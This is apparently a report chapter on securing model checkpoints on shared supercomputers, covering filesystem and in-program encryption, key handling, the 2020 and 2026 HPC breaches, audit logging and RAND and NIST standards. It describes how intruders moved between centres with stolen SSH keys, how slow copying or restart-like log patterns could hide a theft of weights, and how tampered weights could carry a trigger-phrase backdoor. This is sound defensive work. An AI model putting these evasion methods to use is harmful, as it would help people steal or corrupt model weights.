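A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores and locks itself when it loses power. *IBM Storage Scale: Encryption* (2024) explains that GPFS storage servers unlock their drives with a master key that they fetch from a separate key server. A thief who pulls out a drive can't read its contents, and an administrator can erase everything on it at once by replacing the encryption key inside it.

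While the system is running, the drive decrypts every block a server asks for, and the data then crosses the network unencrypted. Anyone who could read Anna's checkpoints on an unencrypted drive can still read them, including another user if the permissions are too loose. The method's advantage is its small effect on performance, which IBM describes as close to unmeasurable.

### GPFS with an external key server

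GPFS can also encrypt files on the node that writes them. Aderholdt and colleagues noted in 2015 that GPFS had this feature and Lustre did not. When a program creates a file, the filesystem's policy rules determine whether GPFS encrypts it. If so, GPFS stores the file's own key in the file's metadata, encrypted with a master key. To read the file, a node must get the master key from the key server by presenting a certificate.

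File contents are encrypted on the network and on the storage disks, but file names, sizes and dates stay readable. The encryption rules apply only when a program creates a file, so a new rule does not encrypt checkpoints already on disk.

The certificate belongs to a node, not a person, so if every compute node on a public machine has the same access to keys, only file permissions separate Anna's project from the others. A centre can instead give each group of nodes its own key. *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants* shows this in a worked example, with a deliberate mistake that gives a second tenant access to the first tenant's directory. Root on the second tenant's node can then list a file there with mode 644, but gets an error when trying to read it because the node cannot get the key.

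The same example also registers the storage cluster for both tenants' keys, so root on that cluster could presumably read both sets of files. To exclude storage administrators, a centre has to keep keys off the machines they control and put someone else in charge of the key server. IBM calls this separation the "four eyes principle".

Nodes that use a file also hold its contents unencrypted. Sawdon (2016) explained in *Encryption*, a reply to GPFS users, that the data is unencrypted in the node's buffer memory. The master key also stays in the GPFS software's memory. Some nodes have a local cache drive as well, and IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* warns administrators to protect this cache separately if they let it hold unencrypted data from encrypted files.

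In the version IBM's 2024 guide covers, file encryption works on IBM's AIX and on Linux with x86 or Power processors. That excludes Arm processors, which some newer GPU nodes use.

### Lustre's client-side encryption

Lustre's version uses fscrypt, the Linux kernel's library for encrypting directories. Buisson wrote its documentation, which Simmons posted to the Lustre developers' mailing list in 2020. It works like this:

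1. Someone sets an encryption policy on an empty directory, and every file and subdirectory created there inherits the policy.
2. Someone loads the directory's master key into the kernel of each client that needs it. This is called unlocking the directory.
3. When a training process creates a shard, the client generates a random 16-byte number, the nonce, and stores it with the file's metadata. It then derives a key for that file alone.
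4. The client encrypts the shard in blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and sends the ciphertext to the storage servers, which write it to disk unchanged.
5. To read the shard, a client gets the nonce and the ciphertext from the servers, derives the file's key again and decrypts the blocks.

The derivation in step 3 is, in simplified form:

file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, label + nonce)

HKDF-SHA512 is a one-way function. Anyone with the master key and the nonce can compute the file key, but someone who steals a file key can't work back to the master key, so the theft exposes only one shard. Each block's position in the file also affects its encryption, so identical blocks in a shard produce different ciphertext.

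Lustre servers never receive an encryption key, so even an intruder who can read a server's memory can't obtain the weights. The Lustre Wiki recommends this encryption for data that must stay confidential "even from storage administrators".

Nobody can open an encrypted file without the key, but a user with the right permissions can still list the directory, see file sizes and dates, and delete files. File names may be visible too. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) reports that Lustre 2.15 can encrypt file names, but that the 2.15.2 update turns this off by default. Unless an administrator turns it back on, a path such as `chemistry-finetune/release-candidate-2` stays readable.

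Teams should save checkpoints in an encrypted directory from the start. Moving an unencrypted checkpoint into one makes an encrypted copy and deletes the original, but the deleted data may remain on disk. Copying a shard to an ordinary directory with `cp` writes it unencrypted.

Encryption also complicates backups. A backup program needs the key to open the files, but once it has the key, it reads them decrypted and can write them to tape unencrypted. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023) describes work, then at the proof-of-concept stage, on tools that would let administrators copy the ciphertext without asking users for their keys.

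### Who can read an unlocked directory

Once someone unlocks a directory on a node, ordinary file permissions control access to it there. Suppose Anna unlocks bigmodel's checkpoint directory on a login node to check a file. If the shards have mode 644 and the directories above them are open to everyone, every user logged in to that node can read the shards. Those users still can't read them on nodes where nobody has loaded the key.

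Root on an unlocked node can switch to Anna's account and read the files, or take the master key from kernel memory and use it elsewhere. Locking the directory again removes the master key from memory, but the keys for files still in use stay there, and fragments of decrypted data can survive in freed memory.

The University of Tübingen offers this kind of encryption on its Lustre system. Following its guide, users unlock a directory at the start of a batch job and lock it at the end. If the job crashes or reaches its time limit, the lock command may never run, and the key could still be on the node when another project's job starts there. A centre can prevent this by having the scheduler lock all directories after every job, however the job ended.

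### Who creates and holds the keys

The fscrypt tool generates a random master key and encrypts it with a second key, called a protector, which a password unlocks. Several protectors can encrypt the same master key, so several people can unlock the same directory with different passwords.

In Ihara's 2023 scheme for dividing administrators' duties, the security administrator creates each tenant's protector and gives its passphrase to the tenant's administrator. Even root on the tenant's own nodes can't create a file in the directory until someone enters the passphrase there.

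The system administrator never receives the passphrase, but the security administrator types it on a management node that the system administrator helps run. Someone with full root access on that node could record it. The security administrator also knows the passphrase even after the workflow ends and the account is locked.

At Tübingen, a project's own administrators create the policy and decide who can use it. A new member creates a protector with a temporary password and sends that password to the group administrator, who adds the protector to the policy. The member must then change the password. The centre's staff don't routinely handle keys, although they keep backups of the wrapped keys.

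Batch jobs weaken the arrangement because nobody is there to type a password. Tübingen's sample script reads the password from a file with mode 600, which has to be outside the encrypted directory. If that file is in Anna's home directory, an administrator with root access to the home filesystem can read it and unlock the checkpoints. Snapshots and backups of the home directory would also contain the password. The University of Münster's *Data Encryption*, which covers a different tool called gocryptfs, has users pass the password to the job in an encrypted environment variable.

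### Encryption in the training program

A training program can encrypt a checkpoint before writing any of it. The filesystem then handles only ciphertext on every node, so having an account on a node where the run is active no longer helps another user read the checkpoint. The weights are unencrypted only in the memory of the program's own processes.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the Safetensors file format to encrypt checkpoints. It encrypts each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix) with its own random key, encrypts that key with a master key, and stores the encrypted key in the file's header. A program that loads the file gets the master key from a local file or a key server and decrypts only the tensors it uses.

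The encryption method, AES-GCM, also gives each tensor a tag that reveals any change. If a project member without the key altered the weights, loading them would fail. Lustre's encryption does not guarantee that tampering with the stored data will be detected.

The header stays readable so that existing tools can find the tensors. It lists their names and shapes, so an outsider could work out much of the model's design. It adds only about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters.

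Zhu and colleagues also let users encrypt only some tensors to save time. This makes sense for a fine-tuned model whose other layers are already public, but it would expose the unencrypted layers of a model trained from scratch. Encrypting only the 16-bit model file would also leave the weights exposed, because the optimizer file holds another copy of them.

The format is designed for distributing finished models, and a training team would have to adapt it to sharded checkpoints. Alternatively, PyTorch's checkpoint library can pass each shard through a user-supplied function when saving and through the reverse function when loading. PyTorch describes a version that compresses the data, and a copy of the source code on Gemfury, a package-hosting service, mentions encryption as another use. A team would have to write the encrypting version itself, and if it also wants compression, it should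 compress before encrypting because ciphertext doesn't compress.

### Getting the key to every rank

CryptoTensors assumes a trustworthy key server and does not cover how to protect that server or distribute keys. Those two tasks are much of the difficulty in a large run. A job with 1,024 ranks needs the master key on every node when it starts and again after each restart, which is often on different nodes. Llama 3's training was interrupted almost nine times a day, so key distribution has to be automatic.

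One workable sequence, which combines parts of existing systems, would be:

1. The team stores the run's master key on a key server outside the cluster and registers which jobs may use it.
2. When a job starts, one process on each node proves that it belongs to the job and gets the key over an encrypted connection.
3. That process passes the key to the node's other ranks through memory.
4. For each shard, the rank generates a random key, encrypts the data, and saves the wrapped key with the shard. It doesn't have to contact the server again for later saves.
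5. After a crash, the new job repeats steps 2 and 3, unwraps the saved keys and loads the shards.

Having a single rank fetch the key and broadcast it would reduce the load on the server. But *Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher and colleagues, 2023) points out that traffic between the ranks of a job normally crosses the network unencrypted. They consider this a fairly low risk for intermediate results, which are hard to interpret. However, anyone who intercepted a master key sent this way could use it to decrypt every checkpoint.

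Automatic release also lets anyone who can impersonate the job get the key. Nolte and colleagues, whose system runs at the University of Göttingen's computing centre (GWDG), assume that an intruder already has root on the ordinary nodes, so they release keys only to a separate group of nodes where even root cannot log in. In the current service, GWDG's *Secure HPC*, each of these nodes authenticates with its own private key, users' software signs their jobs, and batch scripts are encrypted. Users still have to trust the people who control the key server and the nodes' system images.

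HPE, CSC and AMD tested an even stricter design, which Richardson (2022) presented. It used a one-time key that a single compute node could fetch once. That protects against reuse of an old request, but a training run would need a new grant for every node at every restart.

### What encryption costs

Buisson tested encryption on Lustre in 2022, using one client with a 20-core processor that wrote to 20 flash drives over a fast InfiniBand network. Early versions lost 30–35% of write bandwidth and 20–25% of read bandwidth. After improvements, the loss was 5–10% for large writes, 15% for small writes and less than 10% for reads. Buisson gave the same figures in 2023. Tübingen warns its users of losses of up to 30%, depending on the workload.

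Encrypted Lustre files also don't support direct I/O, a way of writing that skips the kernel's memory cache. A checkpoint program that uses direct I/O will still work but may be slower.

Nolte and colleagues tested other encryption layers. One, dm_crypt, reached 80% of the ideal speed, while a real medical workload that scores stages of sleep ran at 97% of its normal speed. The second figure is higher because the workload spent most of its time computing, as a training run does.

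CryptoTensors, by Zhu and colleagues, reports the newest measurements, taken on a server with 512 GB of memory and a single hard disk, with each test repeated 20 times. Saving a 32-billion-parameter model in PyTorch took 150 seconds with encryption and 77 without. The unencrypted save moved data faster than one hard disk can normally write, so much of the data was probably still in memory when the timer stopped. On slower storage, encryption would increase the save time by a smaller percentage.

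Encryption itself accounted for less than half of the extra time. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption took 0.046 seconds and copying the data in memory took 0.165 seconds. Better software could avoid some of that copying.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a 1 TB checkpoint. Suppose 1,024 ranks each save about 977 MB, and the filesystem takes 50 seconds to write the data.

| Method | Figure used | Time added to the save |
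|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drives | Almost unmeasurable | About 0 |
| Lustre, after improvements | 5–10% less bandwidth | 3–6 seconds |
| Lustre, Tübingen's upper limit | 30% less bandwidth | 21 seconds |
| Training program | 0.7–1.1 seconds per GB on each rank | About 1 second |

The last row assumes that the ranks encrypt in parallel without slowing each other down. A single process would need 11 to 19 minutes to encrypt the whole terabyte. The Lustre figures may be too high, because a thousand clients share the encryption work and the storage servers are likely to be the bottleneck. The table omits GPFS because IBM gives no figure and warns only that file encryption uses processor time on each client.

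Asynchronous writing should hide nearly all of this delay. PyTorch's asynchronous save signals once when it has copied the checkpoint to local memory and again when it has finished writing. Training can continue after the first signal, and encryption can happen before the second. Even a 71-second save fits within the 24 minutes between Apertus checkpoints. If training instead stopped for the extra 21 seconds at each checkpoint, the run would lose about 1.5% of its time.

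Encryption still uses processor time and memory that the training program needs, and CryptoTensors used about 50% more memory at its peak when saving to a file. If a job starts a final save just before its time limit, the save has to finish before the job ends. Decryption also delays each restart, though at CryptoTensors' speed of about 1.5 seconds per GB, each rank would need less than two seconds.

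### Losing the key

Performance is therefore a weak reason not to encrypt checkpoints. The risk of losing the key is a better one, because a lost key makes every checkpoint unreadable at once. For a run like Apertus, that could waste 6 million GPU hours. Tübingen tells its users that it can't recover their data if they lose the password, and IBM treats the loss of a master key as the loss of everything the key protects. A key server that fails during a restart also leaves thousands of GPUs idle until it is running again.

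Teams can reduce this risk by keeping more than one way to get the key. With fscrypt, two or three people can each have a protector for the same policy. Tübingen also advises users to copy the protector and policy files elsewhere, because a password is useless without them. GPFS can wrap a file's key up to eight times with different combinations of master keys, and IBM recommends a second key server that takes over if the first fails. Before the main run, a team should also try restarting a small run from an encrypted checkpoint using only the backup key.

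Each extra copy of a key gives attackers another chance to steal it. But an fscrypt master key is at most 64 bytes long, so a team can keep a copy offline in a safe, which would be impractical for petabytes of checkpoints. Leaving some checkpoints unencrypted in case the key is lost would remove most of the benefit of encryption.

### What each method stops

The table assumes that bigmodel's run is active and that the project's keys are not stored where the intruder can read them. "Permissions" means that encryption adds no protection, and the file's mode and access control list determine who can read the file. For tapes, the table does not account for any encryption by the tape drive.

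| Threat | Drives or storage servers | GPFS encryption | Lustre client-side encryption | Training program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user | Permissions | Permissions on nodes that can get the key, blocked on others | Permissions on unlocked nodes, blocked on others | Blocked |
| Another project member | Permissions | Permissions on nodes that can get the key | Permissions on unlocked nodes, or anywhere if the member can unlock the directory | Blocked unless the member has the key |
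| Storage administrator | Can read | Blocked if the administrator controls neither the key server nor a node that can get the key | Blocked without root on an unlocked client | Blocked without root on the run's nodes |
| Root on a compute node | Can read what the node can reach | Can read files whose keys the node can get | Can read on unlocked nodes | Can take the key or weights from memory on the run's nodes, blocked on others |
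| Stolen tape | Readable | Readable if the backup node had the key | Readable if the backup client had the key | Unreadable |

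## Stolen accounts, detection of copying, and security standards for weights

File modes, access control lists and nodemaps all let in someone who logs in with Anna's credentials. In May 2020, intruders used stolen accounts to move from one European supercomputing centre to another, and several centres had to shut down.

### The May 2020 intrusions

Users normally log in to a supercomputer with SSH, a program for encrypted remote access. Many use a pair of keys instead of a password. The public key goes on the supercomputer, and the private key stays in a file on the machine the user connects from. A passphrase can protect the private key, but SSH doesn't require one.

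Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes leading the response to the attack at the University of Bath in England. Researchers who use large machines often have accounts on as many as they can get, and may keep a private key on one machine to log in to another. SSH also keeps a list of the systems a user has visited, and often a settings file with the username and key for each. Davenport calls these two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". An administrator sees only the public key and can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase.

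The intrusions generally went like this:

1. The intruders logged in with a stolen account.
2. On some systems, they used a software flaw to become root.
3. They searched for other users' private keys that had no passphrase.
4. They used those keys to log in at the next centre.

Steps 2 to 4 come from an anonymous post by someone who worked at a British centre. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) quotes the post. Cado Security also examined two of the intruders' tools. One was a small program that gave a root shell to anyone who ran it, and the other removed the intruders' traces from log files. Bath received hashes of two such files from another British centre. The log cleaner's hash also appears in Cado Security's list, and this match links the British case to the attacks elsewhere.

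The centres were closed for about a week to a month. DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* covers Freiburg, and Infosecurity Magazine covers Edinburgh. The other rows in the table come from the centres' own accounts, including LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), CSCS (2020) and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2020).

| Centre | What happened | Return to service |
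|---|---|---|
| Freiburg (NEMO) | Intruders used a stolen account and became root, possibly from 9 January | Not stated |
| Edinburgh (ARCHER) | Intruders exploited the login nodes, and the centre replaced all passwords and SSH keys | Not stated |
| LRZ | Intruders entered and manipulated the systems | Still closed to outside logins on 1 June |
| CSCS | The centre shut down on 14 May | By 27 May |
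| KIT | Intruders used stolen account data | Mid-June, at first without SSH keys |
| Bath (Balena) | Intruders arrived through accounts at other centres | 22 May |

Sites can be slow to shut down a system after a warning. At Bath, an email about trouble at ARCHER reached the system administrator late on 11 May. Davenport authorised a temporary stop to outgoing access the next evening, and users learned that the system was offline on the afternoon of 13 May, 40 hours after the first email. The university's mail system had meanwhile classified the incident messages as spam.

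Nobody has publicly established the motive. EGI (2020), a European federation of research computing centres, said some of the affected machines had cryptocurrency-mining malware. Davenport suspected the mining might be camouflage, while LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, called both mining and the theft of coronavirus research unproven theories. As of 2026, Davenport still did not know which flaw the intruders had used to gain root access.

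### What the intruders could have read

Suppose Anna kept a private key without a passphrase on a university cluster, and an intruder used it to log in to the supercomputer where bigmodel was training. Logged in as Anna, the intruder could read her personal directories, every shared checkpoint in bigmodel, and the files of any other project she belonged to. If the intruder also gained root on the login node, they could switch to other users' accounts and read any of their unencrypted files that the node could reach.

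The intruder could not have read checkpoints that the training program had encrypted, unless the key was in Anna's home directory or in the memory of a node the intruder controlled.

Davenport told the university on 19 May that there was evidence the intruders had done preparatory work, but no evidence "either way" on whether they had taken anything. Bath limited its exposure with a rule against keeping sensitive data on the cluster. A team training an unreleased model can't follow that rule, because the checkpoints have to be on the machine.

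Several centres tightened their login rules afterwards. KIT now requires a one-time code as well as an SSH key for interactive logins. Keys for automated work need no code, but each can run only one command, which staff must approve. This would have stopped an intruder from moving on with a stolen key alone. But a key approved for downloading results could still fetch checkpoints stored in the same directory, and one-time codes don't help once an intruder has taken over an open session.

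Lincoln Laboratory also limits what a stolen account can do inside the system. Users can log in to a compute node only while they have a job running on it, according to Prout and colleagues. This keeps an intruder off nodes where other people are working, but the intruder can still open any file the stolen account has access to.

### Breaches in 2026

An intruder may have stolen keys of the same kind from the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026) reports the first findings of RIKEN, which operates Fugaku. Between 10 and 13 November, the intruder entered the internal operations network through a public web page showing the system's status. RIKEN noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, confirmed the intrusion the following afternoon and shut Fugaku down 12 hours later.

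The intruder took files from users' home directories, including research data and keys for other systems, and tried some of the keys. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026) reports that RIKEN counted 430 stolen credentials, including 233 private keys without a passphrase. Japan's science minister said that a key giving administrator access to Fugaku's servers had also been taken. 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026) reports that Kyoto University responded by turning on multi-factor login so that stolen keys could not open its own supercomputer.

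RIKEN has found no specific evidence that research results leaked. Its user database also held details of people who use Rikyu, a new machine with 1,600 GPUs for AI research, but the published findings don't mention model weights.

South Africa's Lengau cluster had a similar breach in late May. The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline* reports that the breach affected credentials and keys, and that the operator had no evidence that research data was compromised. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the science minister, in a reply to parliament, blamed vulnerabilities in the ageing system.

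Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* describes a much larger alleged theft, of more than 10 petabytes from the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, which serves over 6,000 clients. Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* calls the incident unverified. Copying that much data at 10 gigabits per second would take about three months.

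No theft of model weights from a shared supercomputer appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a centre may be unable to tell what an intruder copied, especially if the intruder removed traces from the logs.

AI has also made this kind of attack cheaper. Moving through several centres takes many steps, and in early 2026 the cheaper models tended to get lost on long tasks. By August 2026 they could complete many moderately complex hacking tasks, according to tests by the security company XBOW described in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026). In XBOW's tests of web applications, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for GPT-5. Some of the capable models have open weights, so an attacker can run them without a provider monitoring their use.

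Five days before the Fugaku intrusion began, Japan's government warned that attackers were probably using AI to search for weaknesses in public websites. RIKEN's published findings do not establish that this attacker used AI. RIKEN used AI to recheck its logs and found that the intruder had also accessed users' addresses and telephone numbers.

### How long a copy takes

The 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. Transferring them at 10 gigabits per second takes 112 seconds.

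| Speed | Weights only, 140 GB | Full checkpoint, 980 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 400 Gbit/s | 2.8 seconds | 20 seconds |

The last row uses the external capacity that Coles and colleagues report for CSCS. One person would rarely get all of it, and the thief's own connection or the disks would probably be slower. A thief could also use a compute node at the centre to shrink the file before copying it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each cuts 140 GB to about 35 GB, usually with some loss of quality.

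Staff would have to act within minutes to interrupt such a transfer. After confirming the breach, RIKEN took about five and a half hours to isolate the system that the intruder had come through. That is long enough to copy 25 TB at 10 Gbit/s.

Kranzlmüller said in 2020 that LRZ would notice immediately if someone moved large amounts of data out at once without consulting the scientists concerned. A thief could instead copy the data slowly. Sending 140 GB over 30 days takes an average of only 0.43 megabits per second, less than a typical video call. Research centres also send out large datasets every day, so an alarm set low enough to catch this would go off constantly.

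During the Apertus project, internet providers alerted CSCS to traffic from its network that resembled an attack. The traffic came from users crawling the web, partly to check which sites had opted out of AI training. CSCS has since updated its monitoring. The crawl was noticeable because it contacted so many sites, but a stolen checkpoint can be sent to a single address over an ordinary encrypted connection.

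### What audit logs record

Network monitoring can show that data left the centre, but filesystem logs are better for finding out which files someone opened. Lustre can record this in its changelog, which Robinhood also uses to follow changes to files. In a 2019 talk, Buisson said that version 2.11 had added auditing. Each record includes the user and group IDs and the client's network address. Lustre can also log refused attempts, so the log would show someone trying to open a series of checkpoints they weren't allowed to read.

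Administrators have to set this up by registering a changelog reader on each metadata server. They also have to enable all record types, because otherwise the log omits opened files and refused attempts. Finally, they need a process to collect the records and store them elsewhere.

Lustre's changelog records that a program opened a file but not how many bytes it then read, because the metadata server that writes the changelog does not handle file contents. Lustre also limits duplicate open and close records to keep the log smaller, so the log may not include every read of the same shard.

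Administrators can enable file audit logging on a GPFS filesystem. It records when programs open, close, rename or delete files or change their access control lists, along with the path, time, user and node. GPFS can keep these logs where ordinary users can't alter them. Like Lustre's records, they show that an account opened a checkpoint but not whether a copy left the centre.

If the metadata servers at Bath had recorded every opened file in 2020 and sent the records to a separate machine, the log cleaner on the login node could not have removed them. Investigators could then have listed the files that a stolen account opened during the attack. An intruder who had root and switched between accounts would still have been hard to trace, because the log would show whichever account the intruder was using at the time.

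### Why a theft looks like ordinary work

If the intruder, logged in as Anna, copies `step5000`, the changelog gets 1,024 records of user 1001 opening a shard. It gets the same number of records, with the same user number, if Anna restarts the run from that checkpoint.

The client addresses may differ between a restart and a copy. On nodes with four GPUs each, a restart with 1,024 ranks uses 256 nodes, and each opens about four shards. When someone copies the checkpoint through a data transfer node, a single client opens all the shards. But merging the shards into one file for evaluation or moving the checkpoint to the archive produces the same pattern. An alarm for it would flag some thefts, but also a lot of legitimate work.

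The intruder could also copy the files inside a batch job, in which case the records would come from a compute node. Lustre lets administrators choose which groups of clients to record. Leaving out the compute nodes would hide such a copy, but it would also make the log much smaller, since the Apertus training data alone was in about 2,800 large files that many ranks read at the same time.

Combining several records gives a better chance of noticing that an account has been stolen. Anna may never have logged in from that country before, she may be asleep, or the transfer may go to a server that nobody in bigmodel has used. LRZ also took the time of day into account when it reopened in 2020, allowing logins only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when its staff could watch the system more closely.

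A team can also plant a decoy, such as a file called `final_70b.safetensors` that nobody has a reason to open. On Linux, this can be a sparse file, which appears to be 140 GB but takes up almost no disk space. If the centre's backups and scanners skip the file's contents, any record of someone opening it should be investigated. The centre has to agree to watch for such records because ordinary users usually can't read the audit log.

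### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known standard for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report is mainly for companies that train the most capable models. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
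|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency's ordinary operation | About a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency's highest-priority operation | Years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people read them. They also recommend a programme against insider threats, several independent layers of defence, and tests in which outside experts try to break in. For the higher security levels, they want confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while a processor is using them.

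The table's resource figures predate improvements in the hacking ability of cheap AI models. If a model can do work that used to take a professional several weeks, an attacker with an SL1 budget may now be able to carry out attacks listed under SL2. Centres should therefore be careful about treating attacks at the lower levels as rare.

### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

NIST, the US standards institute, addresses supercomputers directly but does not focus on model weights. SP 800-223, from February 2024, divides a system into four zones:

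- The access zone contains login nodes, data transfer nodes and web portals.
- The management zone contains the servers that administrators use to run the system.
- The computing zone contains the compute nodes and their fast network.
- The data storage zone contains the parallel filesystems and other storage.

The guidance recommends separating the zones on the network and cleaning compute nodes between jobs, and discusses how to protect data from unwanted changes. It also acknowledges that ordinary security tools can slow a supercomputer too much. The Fugaku intrusion shows why the zones matter, since the intruder got from a public web page in the access zone into the operations network. RIKEN plans to separate its public services from its management network before restarting the machine.

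A companion document, SP 800-234, which NIST published as a draft in 2025, turns this into a list of controls. The draft starts from NIST's standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm, and adapts 60 of them to supercomputers. The standard set requires multi-factor login, least privilege (giving people only the access their work needs), event logging and encryption of stored data. It does not include a separate NIST control on preventing people from sending data out, so a centre could follow the whole set without adding that control.

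### A typical scratch filesystem against both

The next table applies these measures to a shared scratch filesystem like those at the centres described earlier. Individual centres will do better or worse.

| Measure | Source | Typical shared scratch | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies in few places | RAND | Many checkpoints on scratch, with more in project space and archives | No |
| Few authorised readers | RAND, NIST | Often the whole project, plus staff with root | Rarely |
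| Monitoring of reads | RAND, NIST | Available in Lustre and GPFS, but administrators have to enable it and review the records | Varies |
| Protection against insiders | RAND | Mostly rules for staff, with few technical limits | Partly |
| Multi-factor login | NIST | Common since 2020, but not universal | Often |
| Separate network zones | NIST | Storage servers are separate, but every compute node mounts the filesystem | Partly |
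| Clean nodes between jobs | NIST | Schedulers end old jobs, but may not remove a hidden program | Partly |
| Encryption of stored data | NIST | Sometimes on the drives, rarely with a key for each project | Partly |

A filesystem like this probably falls between SL1 and SL2. Closed directories stop a curious outsider, and multi-factor login stops someone who has found a key but lacks the second factor. The 2020 intruders got past the defences of several national centres without needing a state's resources. SL3 would also require strong protection against insiders, which is difficult when an administrator can read every unencrypted file.

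A training team could improve several rows itself by keeping fewer checkpoints, putting them in a directory restricted to a small group, and encrypting them in the training program. Better monitoring and network separation depend on the centre. SL4 and SL5 are unrealistic on a machine where thousands of people run their own software, so a model that needs those levels should be trained somewhere else.

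### Models that will be public anyway

The best argument against this work is that little about many models trained on public supercomputers needs to be kept secret. The Apertus team, for example, published its weights, training code, data pipeline and intermediate checkpoints. Someone who copied the weights during training would have gained a few months' early access to a model that anyone could later download for free. Tighter limits on access would also have slowed the engineers and researchers who needed those files to finish the run.

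This argument is largely right about Apertus, because SL3 protection would be hard to justify for a file that its owners are about to publish. But it depends on the owners releasing the model, on schedule and in the form a thief would find on disk.

Some national models have restricted licences. GPT-NL is a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer, Snellius. They trained it on Snellius and announced that they would license it to users instead of putting the weights online for anyone to download. Dutch news publishers agreed to provide text in return for a share of the licence income. A stolen checkpoint would let people use the model without paying or accepting the terms, and the publishers might not offer their text again. Companies also use public supercomputers and may never intend to release their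 models.

An early copy can also differ from the release in ways that matter. Most checkpoints on scratch come from pre-training, before the developers have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. This difference matters less for projects like Apertus that also publish the base model, and people can fine-tune refusals out of other open models. An early copy is a bigger concern if the developers haven't finished testing. They might find that the model helps with dangerous work or repeats private data from its training text, and decide not to release that version, but they can't withhold it from a thief who already has the weights.

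Tampering is the most serious concern for a model that will be released openly. If an intruder with write access changes the weights before release, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version. The change could be small enough to leave test scores unchanged and affect the model's behavior only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The damage would grow with the number of people using the model.

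To detect such a change, the training program can compute a cryptographic hash of each shard before writing it and send the hash to a machine outside the cluster. The team checks the files against these hashes before every restart and again before publication. This catches changes to the files on disk and takes far less effort than keeping the whole model secret, but it doesn't help if the intruder can alter the program or the weights in memory.
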